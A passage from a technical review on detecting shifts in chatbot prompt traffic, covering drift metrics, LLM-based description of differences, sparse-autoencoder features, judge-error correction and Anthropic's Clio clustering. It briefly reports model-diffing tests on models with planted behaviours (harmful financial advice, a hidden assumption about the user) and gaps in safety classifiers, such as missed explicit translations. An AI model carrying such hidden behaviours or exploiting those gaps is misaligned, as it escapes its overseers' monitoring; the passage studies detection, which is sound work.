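*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* tests the method with six ways of turning text into vectors. Two are older techniques: TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, and Word2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each word. The others are the language model BERT, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models, Ada-001 and Ada-002. To make the comparison fair, the paper's authors cut every vector to 300 numbers and used ten clusters throughout. Four of the five authors worked for Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring platform that includes the method.

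The researchers simulated shifts by changing the mix of categories in two labelled collections. From 8,966 newsgroup posts in five broad categories, they drew batches of 4,000 with too many or too few posts from chosen categories. They drew batches of 600 in the same way from online comments labelled by the demographic group mentioned. For a natural shift, they compared Amazon food reviews from 2006 and 2007 with later ones.

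The Universal Sentence Encoder and both OpenAI models responded well to the shifts, and none was consistently best. Word2Vec responded poorly, while TF-IDF and BERT did well on some data and badly on other data. The drift value rose with the number of clusters and levelled off between six and ten clusters. It also rose with vector length, up to about 256 numbers.

These results are weaker guidance for a chatbot operator than they appear. Gupta and colleagues measured how high the drift value rose but did not report how often it would raise a false alarm. Splitting a cluster in two can never lower the Jensen-Shannon distance, so a higher value with more clusters doesn't by itself show better detection. The simulated shifts were also large. In one newsgroup test, 60% of the live posts came from the science category. Ten clusters may be enough to detect a change of that size but far too few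 to detect a group of prompts that grows from 1% to 3% of the total.

### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) presents a score for comparing machine-written text with human text, which researchers have since applied to prompts. It also counts texts per cluster, but it fits the clusters to both samples combined, so a subject that appears only in live traffic can get its own cluster. However, the clusters change with every comparison, so the operator cannot follow one cluster's share from day to day.

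MAUVE compares P and Q with a range of mixtures, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, as λ goes from 0 to 1. Each mixture gives two measurements. KL(Q‖R) is large when live traffic contains many prompts of a kind that was rare in the reference sample, and KL(P‖R) is large when kinds of prompt that used to be common have disappeared. The score turns them into a point

( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

where c is a scaling constant. As λ varies, the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The area is 1 if P and Q are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate.

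At λ = ½, the average of the two measurements is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so MAUVE shares that measure's weakness with small slices. If c is 5 and one cluster holds exactly the dose questions, their rise from 1% to 3% gives a MAUVE of about 0.9995. Seegmiller and Preum found MAUVE the best of four measures at telling real shifts in WildChat from random splits. But the random splits averaged 0.96, so sampling noise would hide the rise in dose questions.

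Combining both measurements into one area also hides the direction of the change. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) favours reporting two numbers instead. The direction matters to an operator because new kinds of prompt may need new tests, while prompts that have stopped arriving mostly make old tests less relevant.

MAUVE values from different set-ups are hard to compare. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score for one unchanged model and dataset depended on the number of samples and clusters, and had not stabilised at 5,000 samples with the standard one cluster per ten samples. With mean-pooled vectors, inserting stray tokens amounting to 10% of the text brought the score near zero, so it could not distinguish moderate damage from severe. Their alternative compares all the token vectors for each text, without clustering. It matched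 human rankings of generated text better than MAUVE did, but they did not test it on prompts.

### Outlier scores for single prompts

The monitors described so far compare collections. An outlier score instead measures how unusual one prompt is compared with the reference sample, and the daily number is the share of prompts that score above a threshold. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, describe two standard scores. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a prompt's vector to its closest reference vectors (they use three). The Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the average reference vector, adjusted for how widely the reference vectors spread in each direction:

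Δ(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with plain Euclidean distance on 10,000 harmless texts and 2,000 toxic ones. A random toxic text scored higher than a random harmless one 94.4% of the time with Mahalanobis distance and 73.3% of the time with Euclidean distance. But the harmless and toxic texts came from different datasets, so some of the separation may reflect differences in source and style.

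Distance thresholds that work in a few dimensions fail in high-dimensional embeddings. Asadi (2026) points out in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* that an ordinary point in d dimensions lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, that distance is 32 standard deviations, so the usual rule of flagging anything beyond three would flag every prompt. In Asadi's data, this rule did no better than chance with 36 or 64 dimensions, and adjusting the threshold for the number of dimensions fixed most of the problem.

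Asadi also compared the share of outliers with eight other detectors on seven datasets of numerical measurements. Each batch had 500 points. When 2% of them were anomalies, the outlier share ranked the contaminated batch above a clean one 86% of the time on average. Maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier test each did so 60% of the time, and detectors based on cluster or bin counts did so 55% to 58% of the time. The detectors' ranking reversed when Asadi added no anomalies and only changed the proportions of familiar kinds of points. On the three datasets that isolated this effect, the outlier share performed at chance or worse, while maximum mean discrepancy was almost always right.

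The reason for the reversal also applies to prompts, although these data were not text. An outlier score can catch a few questions about a drug that did not exist when the operator collected the reference sample. It will generally miss a tripling of ordinary dose questions, because each new one has close neighbours among the 100 already in the sample.

Hostile prompts are not always outliers either. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used logs from a deployed COVID-19 vaccine chatbot, including messages from a coordinated attack by users of the forum 4chan. They read the attack messages and found that the chatbot's reference material could answer some of them.

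### Topic, language or style

The embedding model strongly affects which changes a monitor detects. Pillutla and colleagues reported that MAUVE could be highly robust to the choice of embedding, but *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), the longer follow-up, concluded that the embedding was crucial to the score's success.

If a service has users in many countries, embeddings may group its prompts mainly by language. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) embedded 1,500 sentences in eight languages with the language model LLaMA-2-7B. The vectors grouped by language, and in 36.2% of comparisons a sentence was closer to an unrelated text than to its own translation. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found the same grouping for Spanish, Portuguese and French, with Spanish and Portuguese close together. If a monitor sorts embeddings like these into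 only a few clusters, the operator may learn little more than how many prompts arrive in each language. A surge of Spanish questions about doses would then look like a general rise in Spanish prompts. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) suppressed the part of the embedding that carries language and found more overlap between languages. Running a separate monitor for each major language is a simpler remedy.

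Measuring drift by wording and by meaning can also give opposite results. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how far human and machine writing drifted over time. With a sentence encoder, which responds mainly to meaning, the human writing usually drifted further. With TF-IDF, which responds to vocabulary, the human writing drifted further in only 22% to 26% of matched pairs. A larger sentence encoder gave the same ordering as the first, by a slightly narrower margin. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that cluster-based scores respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes in style.

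Before relying on an embedding model, an operator can test which kinds of change in the prompts it responds to. In three separate tests, the operator adds 200 questions about doses to one random half of the reference sample, translates 200 prompts in that half, or rewords 200 of them, and then compares how much each change moves the drift score.

### Replacing the embedding model

An embedding's coordinates have meaning only within the model that produced them. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and Ada-002's have 1,536, so the operator cannot subtract one from the other. Vectors from different models are incompatible even when they have the same number of dimensions, and each model's vectors have their own constant component. If the operator replaces the embedding model but keeps the old reference vectors, every live prompt will appear to have moved, although users have changed nothing.

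The operator therefore has to embed the reference prompts again, fit new clusters, set new thresholds and run both monitors side by side for a while. This requires the original text, so an operator who kept only vectors, perhaps for privacy, loses the baseline and all the history. The same problem arises when someone changes the pooling method or the written instruction that some embedding models expect before the text. Seegmiller and Preum embedded prompts with the model under test, which avoids the biases of an outside model, but an operator who does the same must rebuild the baseline each time that model changes. A separate embedding model with a fixed version is easier to maintain.

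### What the operator has after an alarm

Gupta and colleagues describe an alarm on real queries to the search bar of an online design platform. They built the clusters from 500,000 past queries and then monitored 1.3 million new ones over two and a half months. In the fifth week, the daily drift value rose and stayed high. The cluster shares showed that one cluster accounted for most of the change. People then found that its queries were gibberish or in languages other than English, and traced the rise to a change in how the platform's own software processed such queries.

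Users of the product asked for help with that work, so the team added typical examples from each cluster, a list of its most distinctive words and a two-dimensional map of the vectors. An operator who gets an alarm now has a number, a cluster and some sample prompts to read. That was enough to identify gibberish, which is easy to recognize, but it may not be enough to identify a rise in dose questions within a cluster of health questions that has grown from 10% to 11.8% of traffic. An operator who read 20 prompts from that cluster in each sample would find about five dose questions this week and about two in the reference sample, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

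## Finding a difference and stating it in words

In natural-language diffing, a language model reads sample prompts from two collections and writes sentences describing how they differ. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue in *What is different between these datasets?* that operators need such explanations because knowing that data has changed is not enough to act on. For text, their toolbox uses a language model to create interpretable attributes, then compares the datasets on them.

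The most useful way to state a difference is with a predicate, a description that is true or false of a single text. "Asks for a medicine dose" is a predicate, but "the prompts have become more medical" is not, because nobody can check it against one prompt. A predicate defines a slice, so the operator can count the prompts in each sample that satisfy it and put a confidence interval on the change. Unlike a fixed list of categories, predicates can also be chosen after seeing the traffic.

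### Proposing descriptions and checking them

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses two models. A proposer reads a few texts from each collection and suggests descriptions of how the collections differ. A verifier then checks each description on many more texts.

Their system searches for the description that best tells the two collections apart. Draw one text x₁ at random from the new collection and one text x₀ from the old. Let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people would say that the description s fits x₁ better than x₀, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over such pairs:

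CA(s) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

CA stands for classification accuracy. The verifier compares the texts in each pair because asking people to do so is expensive. It gives half a point when it finds no difference between the two texts, so a useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The proposer was GPT-3, which could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so each request held five texts from each side. To choose informative texts, the team trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and ranked the texts by its confidence. They drew ten sets from the top 5% of texts, ten from the top 20% and ten from the whole collection. GPT-3 made two suggestions per set, which gave 60 candidates. The verifier scored each candidate on 400 random pairs, and the system returned the five with the highest scores.

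The test used 54 text classification tasks for which people had already described one of the classes. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 alone produced a description close to the human one on 7% of the tasks. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%. Fine-tuning the proposer on 302 example descriptions raised it to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. GPT-3 is obsolete, so the gain from each step is now more informative than the final score.

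Some of the system's descriptions were better than the human ones. Several papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which matches how the dataset's creators had collected them. In another test, one of the researchers read 20 sentences from each of ten clusters and described each cluster. The researcher's descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the system's best suggestions.

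In all these tests, most texts in a class or cluster had the property to be found. The growth in dose questions from 1% to 3% of prompts is much harder to find. Even the perfect description, "asks for a medicine dose", has a CA of only 0.51, because 96% of random pairs contain no dose question. Among 400 pairs, about twelve would favour the description and four would count against it. A meaningless description that fits half the prompts in both samples would score higher by chance about three times in ten, so with dozens of such candidates, the true description would rarely make the top five. With 10,000 pairs, each meaningless candidate would score higher less than 1% of the time, so an operator looking for small slices needs far more than 400 pairs.

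### What the proposer gets to read

The verifier can only check descriptions that the proposer has suggested. If 3% of live prompts are dose questions, a random set of five live prompts has only a 14% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.97⁵). Ten such sets have a 78% chance of including at least one, but it would usually appear alone among unrelated prompts, with nothing to indicate to the proposer that it was part of a trend.

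Selecting texts with a classifier can help a great deal. Suppose 300 of an operator's 10,000 live prompts are dose questions, and the classifier has learned that such questions are likelier to be new. All 300 would then rank among the 500 prompts it most confidently labels as new, and would make up 60% of the live prompts selected. If the classifier has missed this small change, the selection is no better than random. The operator should also rank each prompt with a classifier trained on other prompts, because a classifier can be very confident about prompts it has memorized.

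Current models can process far more text at once than GPT-3 could. A proposer given 1,000 prompts from each sample would receive about 30 dose questions from this week and 10 from the reference sample. It would still have to detect a difference of 20 prompts among 2,000.

### Giving the proposer a goal

The largest difference between two samples is often one the operator already knows about. If an assistant has just launched in Spain, the proposer may report only that more prompts are in Spanish. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a statement of what the user wants to learn, such as how the side effects of two drugs compare. It then rewrote the proposer's comparisons between two texts as predicates about one, so "is more likely to include slang" became "includes slang".

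The new score, validity, is the average certainty that the predicate holds in one collection minus the average in the other. When every judgement is a clear yes or no, validity is the share of inputs that satisfy the predicate in one collection minus the share in the other, which is 0.02 for dose questions.

The team built 300 artificial problems, each with two planted differences. In one, the first collection was mostly English text about sport, the second was mostly French text about art, and the goal was to find the difference in topic. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the full system recovered the difference relevant to the goal in 27% of the problems. It recovered 15% without the goal, and 8% with the goal but no verifier. Part of the goal's benefit comes from the test's design, since a system without the goal has no information about which difference counts. These scores also reflect strict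 marking, and the full system scored 53% when near matches counted as correct.

Three of the researchers rated suggestions for 100 real problems without knowing whether the proposer had been given the goal. They judged 79% of the suggestions made with the goal fully relevant, compared with 52% of those made without it.

An operator could give the proposer a goal such as "find new kinds of request where a wrong answer could injure someone". This would steer it towards dose questions but away from changes nobody thought to ask about, so it makes sense to run the proposer both with and without a goal.

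### Following descriptions over time

Comparing two samples shows what changed between two periods but not whether the change was sudden or gradual. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, instead treat texts as a stream and look for predicates that become more or less common. With K predicates, the probability of seeing text x at time t is

p(x at time t) ∝ exp(w₁(t)φ₁(x) + … + w_K(t)φ_K(x))

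where φₖ(x) is 1 if predicate k is true of x and 0 if it is false. When a predicate's weight wₖ rises, texts that satisfy it become more common. A penalty on the squared change in each weight from one text to the next keeps the curves smooth.

The weights measure relative change, which suits rare but dangerous slices. In a model with one predicate, adding w to the weight multiplies the odds of the predicate by eʷ. The rise in dose questions from 1% to 3% corresponds to a weight increase of about 1.1, while the rise in code from 20% to 21% corresponds to an increase of only 0.06.

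Gradient descent, the usual way to fit such a model, can adjust the weights but not the wording of a sentence. The method therefore temporarily replaces each predicate with a direction in embedding space, which gradient descent can adjust. It then sorts texts from weakest to strongest match with that direction and asks a language model what kind of text comes late in the list. The answers become candidate predicates. After choosing a first set, the method repeatedly drops the least useful predicate and searches for a better one.

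The team tested this on news articles whose topic, location and language they varied over time. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the learned predicates picked out the same articles as the true ones. The method averaged 0.64, while simply asking a language model for predicates averaged 0.40. When the team shuffled the articles, the method's score fell to 0.47, so it was using their order.

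When applied to 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, with four predicates, the method showed a growing share of users asking for writing or content creation, such as stories based on a given prompt. This is a plausible description of a broad trend, but 1,000 messages are too few to follow a rare one. The published curves give each new message a weight of 1%, so each point carries about as much information as 200 messages. A rise from 1% to 3% would then be a rise from two messages to six, which could easily happen by chance.

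The method is also slow. In a related run that grouped chats by purpose, checking about 100 predicates on 1,024 chats took around 100,000 calls to a language model. Some of the resulting descriptions overlapped. Zhong and colleagues wrote that the algorithm "should only be used for research and not deployed in practice".

### Comparing named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of numbers called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often becomes active on texts that share a recognizable property, and a language model can name that property from examples. The features therefore provide a large set of concepts that no proposer has to come up with.

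In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoder features to compare datasets. They pass every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and count a feature as present if it is active on at least one token. For each feature, they subtract the share of texts containing it in one dataset from the share in the other. They keep up to 200 features with the largest gaps, ignoring gaps below three percentage points. A language model renames each of these features after reading ten texts that activate it and ten that do not, then merges the names into at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge checks how often each hypothesis holds.

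The researchers tested the features on differences they already knew. They compared descriptions of films from one genre with descriptions of other films, and chatbot answers with versions rewritten in another tone. GPT-5 graded how closely the features with the largest gaps matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. Giving GPT-5 both datasets and asking for the main difference scored higher on films (0.90) and about the same on tones (0.78), although GPT-5 was grading its own answers.

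The stronger argument for SAEs is that they reduce token use. Jiang and colleagues report that generating hypotheses with language models alone took two to eight times as many tokens. The difference was largest when they compared one model with nine others, which took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and more than 25 million without it. Once the reader model has processed a text, the text's features can be reused in any number of comparisons. An operator who compares each week's prompts with both a fixed and a rolling reference would save tokens in the same way.

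SAEs may also be better at finding rare patterns. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues mixed 990 ordinary texts with 10 artificial ones that contained odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis. They recovered the planted combinations by looking for pairs of features that appeared together much more often than chance would predict. A language model that read the texts found the combinations in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts. A language model given 2,000 prompts to read could likewise miss 20 extra dose questions among them.

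The published settings would still miss the dose example, because its gap of two percentage points is below the three-point minimum. A gap smaller than the minimum can still be statistically significant. If one feature is active on exactly the dose questions, its z value with 10,000 prompts on each side is about 10, well above the threshold of about 4.9 after a Bonferroni correction for all 61,521 named features. An operator could therefore lower the minimum, or rank features by the ratio of their shares on the two sides.

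Missing features are a more serious problem for safety. The SAE has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found names for only 61,521. They suggest the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". The missing features could include those for poisons, weapons or drug misuse, so a monitor built on the remaining names might describe dangerous changes badly even if it describes harmless ones well. Before relying on such a monitor, an operator should add known dangerous prompts to a sample and check whether the monitor reports them.

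### Language models against sparse autoencoders

The language-model baselines in Jiang and colleagues' cost comparison were fairly basic. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built a stronger one in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* and compared it with an adapted SAE method. They collected two models' answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. The pipeline then grouped similar differences, summarized each group as a hypothesis, and discarded groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

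Kempf and colleagues also improved the scoring. Earlier work had ranked a hypothesis by the gap in how often it held for each model, which mixes two things. They separate frequency, the share of pairs in which a judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one answer, from accuracy, the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model. The gap is then

gap = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

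A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right has a gap of 0.1, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time.

Separating how often a description distinguishes a pair from how often it is then right would help with prompts as well. Suppose an operator pairs live prompts with reference prompts at random. "Asks for a medicine dose" might fit only one prompt in 4% of the pairs, and that prompt would be the live one 75% of the time. "Contains code" might fit only one prompt in 33% of the pairs, and that prompt would be the live one just 52% of the time. The gaps, 0.02 and 0.01, reflect little of this contrast.

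On 500 new prompts, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The language-model method gave more abstract descriptions. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language-model method gave the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. The abstract description is easier to understand, but a simple program can count an exact pattern. Such a count showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

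They also tested models with planted behaviours. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the pairs. Both methods missed a second model's planted assumption that its user was female. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts, so a method that only reads answers could not detect it. An operator who compares prompts would similarly miss what users want when their wording doesn't reveal it.

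These papers mostly compare what models write, so applying their results to what users write is an inference. An important difference is that Kempf and colleagues' language-model method starts from two answers to the same prompt, whereas last month's prompts and this month's do not come in matching pairs. An operator would have to show the model whole batches instead, which is a harder task. The SAE method does not need pairs. The most relevant result may be Jiang and colleagues' film test, which compared unpaired texts and found that GPT-5 did better, but in that test every film in the genre shared the property to be found.

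### How verifier errors distort the count

A verifier's recall is the share of true cases that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

reported share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a verifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 2%. When 1% of prompts are dose questions, it correctly flags 0.9% of all prompts and wrongly flags about another 2%, for a total of 2.9%. If the true share triples to 3%, the flagged share rises to 4.6%, an increase of only about 60%.

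| Recall | False positive rate | Reported share, reference | Reported share, this week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.2 |

For a rare slice, false positives distort the ratio far more than missed cases do, because the verifier could wrongly flag nearly every prompt. Low recall is still dangerous because it makes the problem look small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge for transaction agents in production that caught only about a fifth of defect patterns. With recall that low and a 2% false positive rate, even 10,000 prompts a side would usually be too few to detect the tripling of dose questions.

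If the operator knows both error rates, the equation can be reversed:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This turns 2.9% and 4.6% back into 1% and 3%. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with error rates estimated from a human-labelled calibration set and a confidence interval around the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, meaning that the judge flags true cases barely more often than others.

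Rare slices are hard to measure even with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that a judge deciding whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar had 87% recall and a 3% false positive rate. The false positive rate is based on only three mistakes in 94 cases, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. That estimate is precise enough for a common category but too imprecise for a slice that makes up 1% of prompts.

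Even with 1,000 labelled prompts that are not dose questions, the verifier's false positive rate remains uncertain. If the verifier wrongly flags 20 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1.3% to 3.1%. The corrected reference share could then be anywhere from zero to 1.8%, so the ratio is almost unknown. But the change in percentage points stays close to 2 throughout that range, because the false positives in the two samples nearly cancel out.

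This cancellation requires the verifier to make the same kinds of mistakes in both samples, and a shift in inputs can change those mistakes. Suppose dose questions stay at 1%, but users start pasting recipes full of quantities, and the verifier's false positive rate rises from 2% to 4%. The measured share of dose questions would rise from 2.9% to 4.9%, more than it would if dose questions really tripled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, which starts from the share in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge's results on more data to make the estimate more precise. An operator using it for monitoring would need some fresh human labels from each period.

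Having people read everything the verifier flags is often simpler. With 10,000 prompts a side, they would read 288 prompts from the reference sample and 464 from this week. They would find 90 and 270 real dose questions, which recovers the ratio of 3 without estimating the false positive rate. The verifier's missed cases don't affect the ratio as long as its recall is the same in both samples. An operator can test that by adding known dose questions, in old and new wording, and counting how many of each the verifier flags.

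### Checking descriptions on new prompts

A proposer fits its descriptions to the prompts it is given, so testing them on the same prompts would not be fair. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues split each collection in half. Their system developed its descriptions on one half, and people checked a selection of them on the other.

The results show that a model can greatly overestimate the differences it finds. In airline reviews, the model estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common for a budget carrier than for its parent airline, while people put the gap at 16 points. The model's estimates were also higher than people's for the other four findings that the paper discusses in detail, and roughly double or more for three of them. Part of the overestimate comes from verifier error, and part from scoring the descriptions on the same half of the data that the model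 used to find them. The model's scores were still useful for ranking the findings, and their correlation with people's scores was 0.71.

Repeated prompts from one customer can defeat this check too, because a random split puts some of them in each half. The operator should therefore keep each customer's prompts in the same half, and can also check the following week's prompts to see whether the change has lasted.

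Testing many descriptions raises the chance of a false alarm, just as tracking many properties does. For 60 descriptions, the Bonferroni correction raises the required z value to about 3.3. With 10,000 new prompts on each side, the growth in dose questions would still exceed that threshold, since its z value would be about 6.5 even using the verifier with 90% recall and 2% false positives.

An operator who wants a list of promising leads and can tolerate a few mistakes can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those the operator keeps. The operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank divided by m, multiplied by the tolerated share, and keeps every description up to that point. Zhong and colleagues used this procedure with a tolerated share of 10%. Because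 checking findings with people was expensive, they selected 21 of the 3,296 their system had produced, and kept 13.

The correction for multiple testing has to include every description tested on the new prompts, even those the operator later drops from the report. The operator also needs to merge paraphrases, such as "asks about medicine doses" and "asks how much medicine to take", or one change will look like several independent findings.

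### Why a true description may not be the cause

Even a description that passes every check shows only that something became more common. Zhong and colleagues found that women mentioned children or family more often than men when describing happy moments. They warn that this does not show family matters more to women's relationships, because women might mention people of all kinds more often.

The same caution applies to prompts. After a pharmacy chain links to an assistant, several descriptions of the new traffic could be true, such as "asks for a medicine dose", "mentions milligrams" and "is a short question". The link caused all three changes, but it appears in none of the descriptions. An operator would also respond differently depending on which description they used. One who acted on "is a short question" might test the assistant on short questions and never check whether its doses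 are right.

Researchers can test causes directly when they control the inputs. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues noticed that messages labelled as spam in a public dataset contained more links. They took ten ordinary work messages with links and gave them to a classifier trained on that dataset. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links, so the links affected its decisions.

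An operator cannot rerun last week without the pharmacy's link, but can still look for evidence about the cause. If the link caused the growth, dose questions should have increased on the day it went live and mainly among people who arrived through it. If they increased just as much among everyone else, the operator should look for another cause, such as a flu outbreak or a change in a drug's recommended dose.

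## Labelling conversations and counting the categories

An operator can also describe a shift by having an LLM judge label every conversation as it arrives and then counting the labels. If the share of conversations labelled "health" rises from 10% to 12%, the label describes the change, and no proposer has to search for a description afterwards. The counts form a time series, so the chi-square test, confidence intervals and CUSUM apply to them directly. Labels also reveal much less about users than their conversations do, which lets a company study traffic that its staff are not allowed to read.

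### Discovered and fixed categories

The operator can discover categories by grouping similar conversations and naming the groups, or write a list in advance and have the labeller choose from it. Discovery can reveal a use that nobody expected, whereas a labeller whose fixed list has no category for dose questions will put them under "health" or "other". But a fixed list keeps the same definitions, so this week's counts can be compared with last week's.

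Categories discovered by clustering are hard to compare over time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) that two runs of its clustering tool on the same data produce different clusters. One run might put all dose questions together, while another splits them between a cluster about painkillers and one about children's illnesses. An operator who clustered each week's traffic separately could therefore see a category vanish even though users were asking the same things. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for seeing what each category contains.

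A fixed list also allows comparison between studies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It reuses the 24 topics OpenAI published, with the same definitions and labelling prompt, so that its results can be compared with OpenAI's. The match is not exact because, to save money, the researchers gave each conversation one topic based on its first five exchanges, instead of labelling every message. A long conversation that starts with a recipe and ends with a question about a drug dose would be counted only under recipes.

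An operator can combine the two approaches. When clustering finds a new use, the operator can define a category for it, add that category to the fixed list and relabel stored conversations to measure how common the use was earlier.

### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to discover categories in its traffic. The company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

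Clio has a small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version, read each conversation and answer a question about it, such as what the user wants. The answer is at most two sentences long, and the model is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. An embedding model then turns each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the answers into clusters. The question determines which conversations count as similar, so asking about the topic produces different clusters from asking how users phrase their prompts. Because the answers are always in English, clusters are less likely to form around the user's language than when an operator embeds the prompts themselves.

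A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster after reading 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it. The outside examples help it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The model also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by a cluster's growth or by the share of its conversations in a given language. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49, including $45 for the first step.

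Clio protects privacy in four ways. The summarizing model leaves out private details, Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, the model that names the clusters also leaves out private details, and a final check removes any cluster description that still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These safeguards don't mathematically guarantee privacy, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that private information can still leak through such layered protections.

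### How accurate the clusters are

Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summaries left out some requests. These summaries usually kept the most harmful request, which helps a safety team but makes harmful uses look slightly more common relative to ordinary ones. Clio also places each conversation in only one cluster, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, covered more than one topic.

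To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio clustered them without access to the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20, which put 94% of the conversations under the right topic. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, divided into 18 topics, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and part to Claude's tendency to avoid writing harmful text, which made the test data worse. Even so, Clio was less accurate on the conversations that matter most for safety. The average topic made up about 5% of each set, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately Clio would categorise a use that makes up 1% of traffic or less.

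These accuracy figures apply only to topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. A labeller asked what went wrong in each conversation will name a problem even when nothing did, so the clusters will overstate how often things go wrong. Offering the answer "nothing notable" reduces this error.

Such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote questions for the tool. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use than WildChat. The move from WildChat to Claude's traffic was an input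 shift, so an operator should check a labeller on the traffic it will label.

### Finding errors in safety classifiers

Anthropic also runs classifiers that flag conversations likely to break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes in 500,000 conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Claude scored how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. Clusters where they disagreed pointed to possible errors.

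The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic's rules forbid tracking people. They also wrongly flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

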